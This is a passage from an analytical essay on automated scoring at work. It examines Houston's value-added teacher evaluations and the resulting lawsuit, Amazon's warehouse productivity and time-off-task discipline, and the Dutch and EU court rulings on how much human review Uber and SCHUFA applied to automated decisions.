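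In the three school years from 2011 to 2014, only 20.3, 24.4 and 25.0 per cent of the "ineffective" teachers left. Even if all those who left would have stayed with a better score, the score's average influence on leaving, as measured by the changed-score test, was at most about 0.25. The true figure was probably lower, because some would have left anyway. The opinion gives no departure rate for teachers just above the cut-off, which would have been a useful comparison.

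For some teachers, though, the score was clearly central. The district sent four of them letters saying that the board had accepted a recommendation to dismiss them for lack of pupil progress, low value-added scores or both. The union's president identified twelve members whose permanent contracts the district had moved to end over low scores. Texas law entitled them to a hearing where they could have a representative and cross-examine witnesses, but all twelve resigned, retired or moved to another post before the proceedings took place. The district also approved severance packages for dozens of other teachers it had proposed to remove for poor performance and lack of pupil progress.

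Larger counts of dismissed teachers are less reliable. Ravitch (2017) writes in *Audrey Amrein-Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM* that Houston dismissed 221 teachers in one year based on their scores. The district declined to renew 221 contracts in spring 2011, but Amrein-Beardsley and Collins could not establish how many of those decisions involved EVAAS. A union official said more than 100 did, and the district did not answer the researchers' request for the records.

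### Pressure on the classroom rating

The target gave principals a reason to lower the classroom ratings of teachers with low scores. The teachers in the lawsuit alleged that the district went further and required supervisors to align ratings of teaching practice with EVAAS scores. The district denied having such a policy. Judge Smith found enough evidence for a genuine dispute and did not resolve it.

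Field studies of Houston teachers support the allegation, with limits. In *Houston, We Have a Problem*, Collins (2014) surveyed 882 teachers who received EVAAS scores. Collins disguises the district's name in the article but identifies it as Houston in the dissertation behind it (Collins, 2012). Fifty-eight per cent of teachers said their score did not usually match their principal's rating. These teachers gave 340 explanations, 41 of which described principals who changed a rating to fit the score. One teacher had good appraisals and a low EVAAS score, "so they had to change appraisals to match". Some ratings went up. A veteran whose assistant principal had marked her as a low performer was re-rated "exceeds expectations" once her pupils' results arrived.

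The 41 comments, equal to under 5 per cent of the sample, do not measure how common the practice was. Collins asked for explanations only from teachers whose two ratings disagreed, so the survey would have missed teachers whose principals had already made the ratings match. On the other hand, at most 27 per cent of eligible teachers replied, and those with a grievance may have been keener to do so. Union members made up 69 per cent of the sample, compared with about half of the district's teachers, though their answers did not differ significantly from those of non-members.

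Amrein-Beardsley and Collins also interviewed teachers, and several said the pressure came from above. One said no principal wanted the superintendent to ask why a teacher with negative growth had high evaluations. But another described a principal who went to the superintendent to argue for keeping staff with low scores. The interviews cover only the teachers' side, and the teachers' lawyer had retained Amrein-Beardsley as an expert witness.

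The same study follows four teachers who lost their contracts in 2011, whose records are harder to read than the interviews suggest. The first of them had these results:

| School year | Grade taught | EVAAS, maths | EVAAS, reading | Supervisor's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–07 | 5 | −2.03 | −1.15 | 98.0% |
| 2007–08 | 4 | +0.68 | −0.96 | 98.4% |
| 2008–09 | 3 | +0.16 | +2.03 | 98.4% |
| 2009–10 | 3 | +3.46 | +1.81 | 89.0% |
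| 2010–11 | 5 | none | none | 53.7% |

Her rating fell sharply after her best EVAAS year, so the drop is hard to explain by the principal copying her score. A new principal had arrived, and the teachers believed that their schools, which had been failing federal targets, were under orders to replace staff. The clearest written evidence linking a teacher's rating to test results is in the second teacher's file, though it concerns the school's results rather than her own. Her supervisor noted that she could not have earned a higher rating because the state had judged the school's results "unacceptable".

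The removal target is therefore well documented. The evidence of pressure to align ratings comes from teachers, whose accounts are credible, but nobody has checked them against the principals' accounts.

### What a second rating is worth

Classroom ratings are a useful check on EVAAS scores because their errors have different causes. EVAAS might misjudge a teacher whose pupils already scored near the top of the test and had little room to improve, a mistake that someone watching her lessons would not make. One teacher of gifted pupils told Collins that her principal had called her one of the worst teachers in the school because of her scores, but a school improvement officer who watched her teach saw no decline in her teaching.

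Suppose that the test-based score and the principal's rating each wrongly mark 20 per cent of good teachers as poor, that their errors are unrelated, and that the district dismisses only teachers rated poor on both. It would dismiss 4 in every 100 good teachers (0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04). If principals copy the score, it would dismiss 20. Each teacher's file would still show two ratings, and because they would always agree, the case against each of the 20 would look stronger than before.

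Copying also has a benefit, because the two ratings then agree on more of the poor teachers. If each rating also catches 80 per cent of poor teachers, two independent ratings will both catch 64 per cent, while a score and a rating copied from it will both catch 80 per cent. But a district that wants this trade-off can dismiss teachers on the score alone, which lets everyone see the basis for the decision. Real errors are also seldom independent, since an unruly class can lower the test results and disrupt the lesson that the principal watches.

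In 2014–15 Houston cut the weight of pupil performance in teachers' appraisals from 50 to 30 per cent and gave teaching practice 50 per cent. If principals set the practice rating to match the test-based score, that score determined 80 per cent of the total rather than the official 30.

When principals adjust their ratings after seeing teachers' value-added scores, they also spoil the evidence that the scores work. Researchers often check the scores by seeing whether principals rate the same teachers highly. Grissom and Loeb (2017) cite studies that found positive correlations between the two where ratings had serious consequences. Where principals have adjusted their ratings, part of such a correlation reflects their deference to the scores.

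A principal may change their mind about a teacher for good reasons, such as what they saw when a surprising score sent them back to the classroom. From the file alone, this looks the same as deferring to the score, unless the principal recorded a rating before the score arrived.

### The case for the score

Supporters of value-added measures can reply that principals' ratings were not very informative to begin with. Earlier research that Collins cites found that principals barely distinguished between teachers and rated too many as effective. The teacher in the table had ratings of 98 per cent or more for three years running. In 159 of the 340 survey explanations, respondents said that the classroom rating was always higher than the value-added score, and in only 31 did they say the reverse.

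Classroom ratings can be unfair as well as generous. Another 41 comments were complaints that principals gave better ratings to people they got on with. One English teacher wrote that you did well if you were "in", and saw the test-based scores as a relief for anyone on bad terms with the principal. There is also evidence from hiring that managers can make decisions worse when they overrule a score.

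Most districts did not leave the decision to a formula either. Mathematica's *Beware Hyped Claims of WMD*, a research firm's reply to criticism of the scores in Washington, DC, points out that value-added scores initially made up half of the evaluation there and later 35 per cent. Only about a fifth of Washington's teachers received such a score. This is a fair answer to the claim that software alone was firing people, provided the rest of the evaluation was a separate judgement.

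A score deserves more weight if it stays stable when the teacher's performance has not changed. In Collins's survey, 46 per cent of teachers said their scores were inconsistent from year to year and 42 per cent said they were consistent. Collins likens this to a coin toss, which goes too far because the share of teachers who recall a change is not the chance that a rating is wrong, and some teachers do get better or worse.

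The correlations that Collins cites from other research are more informative. They range from 0.3 to 0.4, where 1 would mean that teachers kept the same relative positions and 0 would mean that one score doesn't help predict another. If the correlation between one year and the next is 0.35 and scores follow a bell curve, then of 100 teachers in the bottom fifth this year, about 36 would be there again next year, compared with 20 by chance, and about 30 would be above average. So the score carries some information, but one year's score is a weak basis for ending a career.

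Averaging helps. If the errors in different years are unrelated, the reliability of an average over k years is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the correlation between single years. With r at 0.35, three years give about 0.62. Houston did keep a list of teachers with low three-year scores. Even so, research that Amrein-Beardsley and Collins cite puts the risk of misclassifying a teacher at about 25 per cent with three years of data.

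*Methodological Concerns About the Education Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS)* (2020) analysed the scores of more than 1,700 Houston teachers and found EVAAS about as valid and reliable as other value-added models, though possibly more biased. The American Educational Research Association's *Trending Topic Research File* describes a 2020 study in which teachers' scores based on autumn tests correlated only weakly with their scores based on spring tests.

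Averaging cannot remove a bias that recurs every year. *All sizzle and no steak* reports that Houston teachers with more poor pupils, English learners or pupils in special education had significantly lower scores. Rothstein cautioned that the data cannot show whether the model was unfair to teachers of English learners or those teachers were less effective. The problem is better established for teachers of gifted pupils, since SAS and the district's head of personnel both acknowledged in 2012 that the tests' upper limit had hurt some of them.

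Economists and education researchers still read the same evidence on value-added models differently, as Amrein-Beardsley, Lavery and colleagues (2023) note in *Evaluating the Validity Evidence Surrounding the Use of Value-Added Models*. If Houston's ratings were too generous, better classroom observation could have made them more informative, whereas aligning them with a volatile test score would have made them volatile too. For *Make Room Value Added*, Goldring, Neumerski and colleagues (2015) interviewed and surveyed principals in six districts that had introduced structured classroom observation. The principals tended to rely less on test scores in staffing decisions, it seems partly because the observations were consistent and detailed.

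### Errors that nobody would correct

Whether or not EVAAS measured good teaching, SAS could make mistakes in calculating a teacher's score, as the district accepted. In Collins's survey, 17 per cent of teachers said they had received scores based on pupils who were not officially theirs. One said a pupil still counted as hers after spending a month in her class and then moving to a disciplinary programme for five or six months.

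A teacher who found such a mistake could not easily get it corrected. The district explained in its FAQ that SAS could rerun the analysis only for the whole district. The district would have to pay again, and the rerun might change every other teacher's report.

Scores depend on each other because each one compares a teacher with the rest. Correcting one record among thousands would probably change most other teachers' scores very little. But Houston reported scores to two decimal places, and a teacher at −1.99 received a different rating from one at −2.01. Judge Smith called the system a house of cards and pointed out that a teacher could not verify her own score without the data behind everyone else's.

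### The ruling and the settlement

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution bars states from taking someone's property without due process of law, and a public school teacher's contract can count as property. Earlier rulings require a school to give its reasons for a dismissal in enough detail for the teacher to show any error in them.

Judge Smith relied mainly on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over positive drug tests. Their urine samples had been destroyed, so they could not have them retested. An appeals court overturned the dismissals, even though the controllers knew how the testing laboratory worked and could question its director. Smith reasoned that Houston's teachers were in a similar position because they had general explanations of EVAAS but no way to check their own results.

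The district argued that the law could not force SAS to reveal its trade secrets. The judge agreed, and wrote that the remedy was to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". By that reasoning, a public employer could buy secret software but could not dismiss people based on results they had no way to challenge.

The district also said the score was only one factor that a hearing officer might consider. The judge answered that, given the district's removal target, it "beggars belief" that an officer would or could freely disregard the score. Before the target existed, at least one officer had been sceptical. In the case of the third teacher whom Amrein-Beardsley and Collins followed, the officer noted that the kind of pupils she taught had probably lowered her scores, and that there were not several years of consistent data on her.

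The teachers' other claims failed. They argued that EVAAS was too flawed to be a rational way of getting effective teachers, but the constitutional test is easy to meet and lets governments use "blunt tools". Rothstein himself had agreed that the scores correlate with teachers' effect on test results. The claim that the system was too vague failed because teachers knew they could lose their jobs over a low score. The teachers also challenged the aligned ratings as a violation of equal protection, but the judge did not see how alignment sorted people into classes.

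The district had asked the judge to dismiss the case without a trial. He refused on the due process claim alone, and the two sides settled in October 2017, before a final verdict. Houston agreed to pay $237,000 in legal fees and to stop using "unverifiable" value-added scores to dismiss teachers, as Loewus (2017) reports in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*. It had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. According to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a statement from the national teachers' union AFT, the restriction applies as long as teachers cannot independently test or challenge their scores, so the district could still use scores that teachers can check. The district also agreed to set up a panel of staff and managers to advise on appraisals.

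The due process guarantee binds public employers, so an employee of a private company could not use the same argument against a secret score. Because the case never went to trial, no court decided whether Houston had told its principals to make their ratings match.

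## Amazon's warehouse productivity system

Amazon's system updates a warehouse worker's productivity figures with every item scanned, whereas Houston's teachers received a new score once a year. A low figure can lead to a written warning before the shift is over.

### What the software measures

Workers start a shift by scanning the barcode on their badge. A scanner or workstation then records each item they handle and the time. The software calculates the gaps between scans and each worker's rate, the number of tasks they complete per hour. The majority staff of the US Senate HELP Committee, which covers health and labour, interviewed workers for a report in late 2024. Some pickers were expected to take 450 items an hour from storage. Some packers had to seal 600 small parcels an hour, or one every six seconds.

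Amazon counts inactivity separately. It used to define "time off task" as any unplanned gap of five minutes or more between scans. In 2024 it told the Committee that it first records "unknown idle time", which builds up when someone is inactive at their workstation, or logged off for at least 30 minutes in total without a valid reason. More than an hour of unknown idle time in one shift counts as time off task.

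Amazon told the Committee that it assesses speed by comparing each worker's performance in a given week with that of others doing the same work at the same site. The slowest 5 per cent may face discipline, though new staff are exempt for their first 160 hours. PressProgress' *Leaked Documents Show How Amazon's Automated Systems Force Canadian Workers to Scan* describes an internal guide that sets the speed target at the level 75 per cent of workers reach or exceed.

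Every week, 20 out of 400 people doing the same job are in the slowest 5 per cent, even if all 400 have sped up since the week before.

### The Baltimore documents

On 4 September 2018, a lawyer for Amazon wrote in a letter to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that protects workers' right to organise, that the company's system "automatically generates any warnings or terminations regarding quality or productivity without input from supervisors". A former worker at Amazon's Baltimore warehouse had claimed that the company dismissed them for legally protected activity. Amazon said the worker had missed productivity targets, so describing the process as impersonal helped its case. *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for 'productivity'* (Lecher, 2019) made the letter public.

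According to the letter, quoted in the NZ Herald, the system generates a termination notice if a worker receives two final written warnings, or six written warnings of any kind, within 12 months. If all 400 workers in the example were equally fast and chance decided the ranking, about 15 would land in the slowest 5 per cent at least six times in 50 weeks. That would be enough for a termination notice if they received a warning every time, which Amazon's rules may not require. According to an internal document from 2020, the workers singled out were those in the bottom group who managed half the expected rate or less.

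The lawyer wrote that Amazon had dismissed "hundreds" of people at the Baltimore site for inefficiency between August 2017 and September 2018. CBS News' *Amazon under fire for software that recommends firing workers* puts the number at about 300 full-time workers, or roughly 10 per cent of the workforce. A warehouse with high turnover employs far more people over 13 months than on any one day, so the share of all workers dismissed for inefficiency was probably below 10 per cent.

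Amazon replied that supervisors can override the process, and that it was "absolutely not true that employees are terminated through an automatic system". The Seattle radio station KUOW reports in *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot* that the company also said its lawyer's statements were wrong and that it was correcting the record with the NLRB. But KUOW also reports that the lawyer's letter described managers stopping a warning if a worker's explanation satisfied them.

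The two accounts are therefore closer than they sound, because software could draft every notice while supervisors remained free to cancel any of them. The key point is then what happens if a supervisor does nothing, and by the lawyer's account the warning goes out. If supervisors seldom step in, the software's output is in practice the decision, even though they can override it.

Neither the letter nor Amazon's reply gives the number of notices that supervisors cancelled. Amazon also said that under 1 per cent of its terminations in 2019 were for time off task or missed rates, according to Vice's *Internal Documents Show Amazon's Dystopian System for Tracking Workers Every Minute* (2022). This figure is a share of all terminations, so it does not show how many flagged workers kept their jobs.

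### Managers who ask for reasons

Cheon and Erickson (2025), in *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, studied the process from the workers' side. Cheon followed three online communities of Amazon warehouse workers between September 2020 and June 2022. She interviewed 16 members, for 81 minutes on average. The interviewees worked at 16 warehouses in 12 states, and none was a manager.

In their accounts, managers are actively involved. When the system shows a gap of more than three to five minutes, the worker has to explain it, which one interviewee called "bridging dead time". Cheon and Erickson describe the manager as a "context prober" who asks whether a low figure has a cause missing from the data and can correct the record.

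One worker said his answers had "varying levels of success". His managers sometimes accepted his explanation and sometimes gave him a warning for something that wasn't his fault. The system recorded another worker as on break for an hour when she had been working. Her managers believed her, which she put down to having a decent relationship with them. A third said managers edited records to hide hours that made their own results look bad. So a manager may change the data for reasons unrelated to whether the worker was at fault.

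The study is good evidence that managers at several sites ask for reasons and sometimes act on them. It cannot show how often a reason changes the outcome, because Cheon and Erickson had no count of flags and no disciplinary records, and they heard only from workers. Members of online forums may have more complaints than their colleagues, and people who had lost their jobs are probably underrepresented. A worker whose manager clears a gap without asking may never learn about the flag.

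### A broken scanner

Amazon's *Accumulated TOT Guidelines*, which appeared online in 2023, describe how this was supposed to work at JFK8, the company's Staten Island warehouse in New York. Vice dates the procedure to 2019. Suppose a picker's scanner breaks. She reports it to a process assistant, a junior supervisor, and waits 25 minutes for a replacement. Later in the shift, she spends another 12 minutes away from her work. The tool, which the guidelines set to record gaps of at least five minutes, adds the two gaps together and shows 37 minutes of time off task.

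A worker whose scanner has broken looks the same in the scan data as one who has wandered off. The system has no record that the scanner failed, that she reported it or that no spare was available. Her manager can add these facts after a "seek to understand" conversation, in which she explains each gap and the manager deducts time for any "true barriers". Both the conversation and any warning must happen by the end of her next scheduled shift.

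The guidelines call for a first written warning at 30 to 59 minutes, a final written warning at 60 to 119 minutes and dismissal at two hours. Earlier warnings within 12 months raise the penalty.

| Her earlier warnings for time off task | Manager deducts the 25 minutes (12 remain) | Nobody deducts them (37 remain) |
|---|---|---|
| None | No warning | First written warning |
| A first written warning | No warning | Final written warning |
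| A final written warning | No warning | Dismissal |

This procedure has two defaults. A warning needs a manager to draft it and someone in human resources to approve it, so if nobody acts, the picker gets no warning. (The Baltimore letter describes the opposite.) But once the manager has begun the paperwork, the broken scanner counts against the picker unless someone records it.

Managers did deduct time off task that had an accepted explanation. A sample form described by Vice leaves out a five-minute equipment fault because a process assistant had confirmed it. In other cases, the time left after deductions still led to discipline. One JFK8 employee had 3 hours and 57 minutes of time off task in a day and justified 72 minutes of it. The remaining 2 hours and 45 minutes exceeded the limit, and Amazon dismissed the employee. In December 2023, a worker in Washington State told his manager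 that his 48 idle minutes came from several trips to the restroom. According to the Senate HELP Committee, the manager exempted 14 minutes for walking there and back, and the other 34 led to a written warning.

These two cases are weak evidence of the usual result. Amazon's lawyers submitted the first to the NLRB while defending the company, and the second comes from a list of disciplinary actions, which would leave out anyone whose explanation had worked. The guidelines require human resources to keep the form from each conversation, so Amazon could measure how often explanations work by counting the workers who were over a threshold before the deductions and under it afterwards.

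### Why agreeing takes less work

The guidelines include the text of the warning, with blanks for the date, the minutes and the worker's explanation. The next sentence begins "These behaviors are violations", whatever the explanation was. A manager can issue the warning by filling in the blanks, but a manager who thinks the tool is wrong has to find the process assistant and confirm the fault before the deadline, while also running a shift. The short deadline does help workers remember what they were doing, and the Committee found two cases in which a worker wasn't told about the consequences for more than ten days. But it also makes an unfinished check more likely to count against the worker.

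The guidelines required every manager to find the worker with the most time off task each shift, called the "top offender", and "engage" them. If that worker had a good excuse, the manager could move on to the next on the list. (Vice describes moving on as compulsory, but the guidelines use the word "may".) The Committee also spoke to low-level managers who had to audit their slowest workers every shift. One called these audits "non-negotiables" and said her own managers confronted her if she skipped them. The Committee does not know how many warehouses require these audits.

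These quotas are for conversations rather than warnings, and a conversation can clear a worker. But the label "top offender" already gives a manager reason to doubt the worker's explanation, and automation bias would add to that doubt. A manager who talks only to the people at the top of the list will also miss workers whose absences the system fails to record. One of Cheon's interviewees described asking a friend at the next station to scan an item for him while he was away, so that the system recorded no gap.

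There is some evidence that managers were under wider pressure to discipline workers. When Amazon paused warnings for speed and quality early in the pandemic, an internal team found that managers gave out more warnings for behaviour, attendance and safety. The Committee takes this increase as a sign of a focus on discipline, but the pandemic might also have contributed by changing attendance and safety problems in the same months.

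Amazon issues so many notices that standard wording is attractive. In the year to April 2020, it issued more than 13,000 "disciplines" at JFK8, which had about 5,300 employees, or about 2.5 per employee, according to Reuters' *Behind Amazon's 13,000 Disciplinary Notices at New York Warehouse* (2022). Based on staff numbers from December 2020, the rate was about 3.6 at a warehouse in New Jersey and about 1 at one in Connecticut. The totals include everything from warnings to dismissals, and the sites may differ in their work and turnover as well as in how strict their managers are.

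The JFK8 procedure had safeguards for the most serious penalties. Before a final warning or dismissal, the manager had to speak to the worker in an office with human resources present, and the worker wrote a statement. Regular staff with 90 days' service, but not temporary agency staff, could appeal against some penalties to the site leader or to a panel made up mostly of ordinary workers.

### Quota laws and the present position

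Amazon has since changed parts of the system. In June 2021 it announced that it would average time off task over a longer period before a manager approached the worker, but according to Reuters it did not specify how long. Amazon still denies having fixed quotas, as it told Fortune (2024). KQED's *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety Rules* quotes the company as saying that it evaluates performance "over a long period of time". This seems inconsistent with the weekly comparison Amazon described to the Committee in September 2024, unless it disciplines workers only on the basis of many weeks' results.

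A California law in force since 2022 requires warehouse employers to tell workers in writing about any quota and the discipline for missing it. Work speeds may not prevent workers from taking meal breaks or using the bathroom. In May 2024 the state's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5,901,700, or $100 for each of 59,017 violations at two warehouses. *California hits Amazon with fines under warehouse worker law* (Jefferson Public Radio, 2024) paraphrases the commissioner's office as saying that the missing notices had led to workers "being disciplined without knowing why". Amazon had argued that its "peer-to-peer" evaluation, which ranks workers against colleagues, made written quotas unnecessary, but the commissioner rejected this, according to 404 Media. Amazon appealed.

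A relative threshold is difficult to announce in advance because nobody knows how fast the slowest 5 per cent will be until the week ends. A worker who knows last week's cut-off can still fall below this week's.

The Legal 500's *Warehouse Quota Notice Laws* (2026) lists six other states that have passed similar laws: New York, Minnesota, Washington, Oregon, Connecticut and Rhode Island. Rhode Island's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require employers to describe quotas and possible penalties when hiring and to give at least two days' notice of a change. Workers will be able to request their own speed data and those of comparable colleagues.

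Such data would help a worker who disputes the calculation or suspects that others get easier work, but they would be of little help to the picker, because her speed data contain the same unexplained 25-minute gap. She would still need someone to confirm that the scanner broke. A separate California law requires employers to corroborate a system's output.

Irizarry Aponte reports in *State Probes Alleged Amazon Safety Violations at Staten Island Warehouse* that New York's labour department opened an investigation of JFK8 in November 2026. The department has made no finding yet. One worker complained that supervisors gave a rate of 150 units an hour while managers called 250 the "new normal" in internal messages, and that staff received neither figure in writing. Amazon responded that it complies with the law and does not use fixed quotas.

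Krytyka Polityczna's *Wyniki kontroli PIP w Amazonie* reports that labour inspectors visited nine Amazon sites in Poland and found that the company had not based its work targets on an assessment of physical effort. Amazon answered that it bases targets on workers' past results and allows for factors that affect performance. Blanka Hasterok, a union representative at Amazon in Poland, said that even managers struggle to explain how the targets are set. If she is right, a manager can ask why a worker was slow but has little basis for judging whether the target was reasonable.

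## Uber's fraud flags and the European test of human involvement

Uber, like Amazon, described its system in two different ways. Its privacy notice said that it used automated decision-making to deactivate users who had committed fraud, but in court it said that people had investigated every case. Four drivers whose accounts it had closed sued in Amsterdam. The district court believed Uber, but the appeal court largely did not.

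Each driver had received a message saying that Uber had deactivated their account for fraud and that the decision was final. Only one of the messages described what the driver had supposedly done. The four drivers could no longer earn money through the app.

According to *Uber judgment*, the law firm BDK Advokati's account of the appeal, software called ERAF used dozens of rules to look for several kinds of fraud and sent its flags to Uber's operational risk team. Under internal protocols, the team had to examine other facts and circumstances as well as the software's information before confirming or ruling out fraud. Closing an account required a unanimous decision by two employees, according to *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, a summary by another law firm, De Clercq.

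Requiring two employees to agree can be a strong safeguard, but as with Houston's two ratings, a second opinion protects people only if it is independent. The employees could meet this requirement by confirming the flag without investigating, so a court needs to know what they did.

### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Automated processing includes profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their reliability or performance at work.

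A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

These protections apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) gives the example of a bank employee who refuses a loan on an AI system's recommendation. Article 22 arguably does not apply, because a person made the decision. Employers therefore have a legal reason to have a person sign off on an automated result, whether or not that person contributes to the decision.

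Europe's data protection authorities tried to close this gap in joint guidelines, last revised in 2018. *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, Metikoš's Dutch annotation of the appeal rulings, summarises their test. Human involvement must be more than symbolic, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. This comes close to meaningful review, in which the reviewer has the information, competence, time and authority to reach a different result, and uses them. However, a reviewer with full authority to clear a driver may have so many flags to process that they never look at the trip records.

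### Why the two courts disagreed

The district court ruled in March 2021, without examining how the risk team worked, that Uber's decisions had involved meaningful human intervention. Dutch civil courts treat one side's statement as proven if the other side does not contest it, and according to Gellert and colleagues the drivers had not contested Uber's description of its team. The drivers therefore also lost their claim to an explanation of the software.

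Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers* quotes Uber as saying that the court had "confirmed that Uber's processes have meaningful human involvement". The court had said so, but only on the basis of a description that no one had disputed. Gellert and colleagues also thought this part of the case was clear-cut, because a whole team had made the decisions.

On appeal, the drivers argued that there had been no meaningful human intervention. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on 4 April 2023 that Uber had not shown the reviews to be "much more than a purely symbolic act" (quoted in Turner, 2023, and WageIndicator's *April 2023*). The ruling was one of three linked judgments about Uber and Ola, a rival ride-hailing company.

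The court wanted to know how the employees had influenced the outcome, but Uber did not explain. The court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted three of the drivers or given them a chance to respond. According to WageIndicator, Uber also gave no examples or figures for cases in which its risk team in Kraków had contacted a driver after a temporary block and based its decision on the conversation.

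The ruling establishes that Uber, which held the evidence, did not show that the Kraków team had done more than confirm the flags. It leaves open whether the team ignored the files. The App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) later overstated the finding when it wrote that the court had found the review to be "nothing more than a symbolic act".

Uber could have supported its account with the reviewers' notes on the four drivers or a count of the flags the team had rejected. If the team had examined 1,000 flags and cleared 250 drivers, for example, a flag would not have settled every case. Such a count would not have proved that the team cleared the right people, but it would have addressed the court's question of whether human involvement made any difference.

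The court reached a different result for the fourth driver (plaintiff 3 in BDK Advokati's numbering) because Uber had held a personal interview before closing the driver's account. The court considered the interview enough to make real human intervention plausible.

| | Drivers 1, 2 and 4 | Driver 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's message | Gave no details of the alleged fraud | Described the driver's behaviour |
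| Contact before the closure | No evidence of any | Personal interview |
| Human involvement | Not shown to be more than symbolic | Plausible |
| Breach of Article 22 | Yes | No |
| Right to information about the automated decision | Yes | Not established |

An interview is reasonable evidence of human involvement, but not a reliable measure of it. At Amazon's JFK8 warehouse, a manager could hold the required conversation and still issue the standard warning. A careful reviewer could use the trip records to clear a driver without calling them.

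The interview also weakened driver 3's claim to information. The appeal court read Article 15 as giving people a right to know how the software works only if the decision was fully automated. Metikoš criticises this narrow reading, arguing that the English and French versions of the law, on which the court relied, also allow a broader one. Austria's data protection authority adopted the broader reading in 2020, when it granted a request for this information even though the decision was not fully automated. Metikoš accepts that the provision is unclear and that the court's view is understandable.

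A practical argument supports the broader reading. If the software flagged a driver for a detour caused by a road closure, the driver needs to know about the alleged detour to explain it, even if two employees in Kraków looked at the case first.

### The order and the penalty

The court ordered Uber to give the three drivers information about the automated decisions. This included the factors Uber took into account and their relative weight "at an aggregate level", but not the full workings of the software. Uber had argued that disclosure would reveal trade secrets and help people evade its fraud checks. The court ruled that these concerns could not justify withholding everything, because Uber could disclose part of the information and still protect its secrets.

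The Amsterdam court required Uber to disclose enough information for the drivers to challenge its decisions, whereas Judge Smith had let the supplier in the Houston case keep its trade secrets.

On 5 October 2023 the district court found that Uber had not complied and owed €584,000 in penalties to two of the drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal. The total is equivalent to 146 days at the penalty rate of €4,000 a day, and it would keep growing until Uber complied. *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), a record of the case by the EU agency Eurofound, gives the same figures.

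The source for Uber's arguments in the penalty case is *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, an account by its opponent, ADCU. Uber had sent the drivers more information about its human review, but nothing meaningful about the profiling or the factors behind the flags. It argued that the decisions had not been automated, and that it needed to protect its security and trade secrets. The judge rejected this attempt to reopen the appeal. She wrote that Uber may also have been "deliberately trying to withhold certain information" to avoid giving insight into its business model, and refused to cap the penalty.

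### Suspended first, reviewed later

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million in a separate case about European drivers between 2018 and 2022. The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 French drivers. The Dutch authority found that Uber's software had temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud and deactivated others, temporarily or permanently, for low customer ratings. CNIL, the French authority that worked on the case, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in *Automated decisions* (2026). The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions.

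Uber is appealing the fine. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that a human reviewed every permanent closure for suspected fraud. Uber also says it never automated permanent deactivations. It calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. The authority says Uber has since stopped the conduct, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*.

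The parties agree that software suspended some drivers before anyone looked at their cases. A driver whom the risk team cleared after ten days would have lost ten days' income, however good the team's review was. An employer that automatically suspends staff without pay while it investigates a flag could face the same objection, because the suspension is itself a decision.

Another case could extend Article 22 from closed accounts to pay. WIE International, a Dutch foundation, has filed a collective action over how Uber's software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides. In its summons, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, the foundation claims both are automated decisions without human intervention. Consultants working for the foundation estimate that 48 per cent of drivers in a Dutch dataset came to earn less per hour, losing €7,508 a year on average. No court has ruled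 on these claims. If they succeed, the case could also matter to employers that let software determine raises.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 from an individual right into a set of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. PPC Land reports that the proposal would let a company decide by software alone even if a human could have made the decision. That would help an employer claim that an automated decision was necessary for a contract, although the employer would still have to let the person affected contest it.

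### When the score is the decision

The gap in Article 22 is wider when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. The first can say it only supplied a number, and the second can say its employee made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this on 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21, about the German credit agency SCHUFA.

A lender had refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and, in broad terms, how its scoring worked, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, took the decisions.

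The Court interpreted "decision" broadly, so the word can include calculating a probability. SCHUFA's calculation was clearly automated, and it was profiling. The Court also held that the score itself significantly affected OQ, because the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Calculating a score is therefore itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person.

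Without this reading, OQ might have been unable to get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have had to give one because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not have given one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. PPC Land reports that in November 2025 a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual score calculations.

The Court set no threshold for "strongly". The changed-score test is one way to interpret it, but the German finding covers only applicants with low scores, which is half of the comparison. Suppose banks refuse 95 of 100 applicants with a low score and 30 of 100 similar applicants with a high one. The score's influence is 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65, well below one, because banks refuse some people with high scores for other reasons. But for someone with a low score, refusal is nearly certain. The Court focused on that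 group, so a score can apparently count as a decision even when only its adverse values nearly determine the outcome.

### Applying the test to employees' scores

A flight-risk score closely resembles a credit score, because in both cases software uses personal data to estimate how likely a person is to do something. Whether a flight-risk score counts as a decision would therefore depend mainly on how managers use it.

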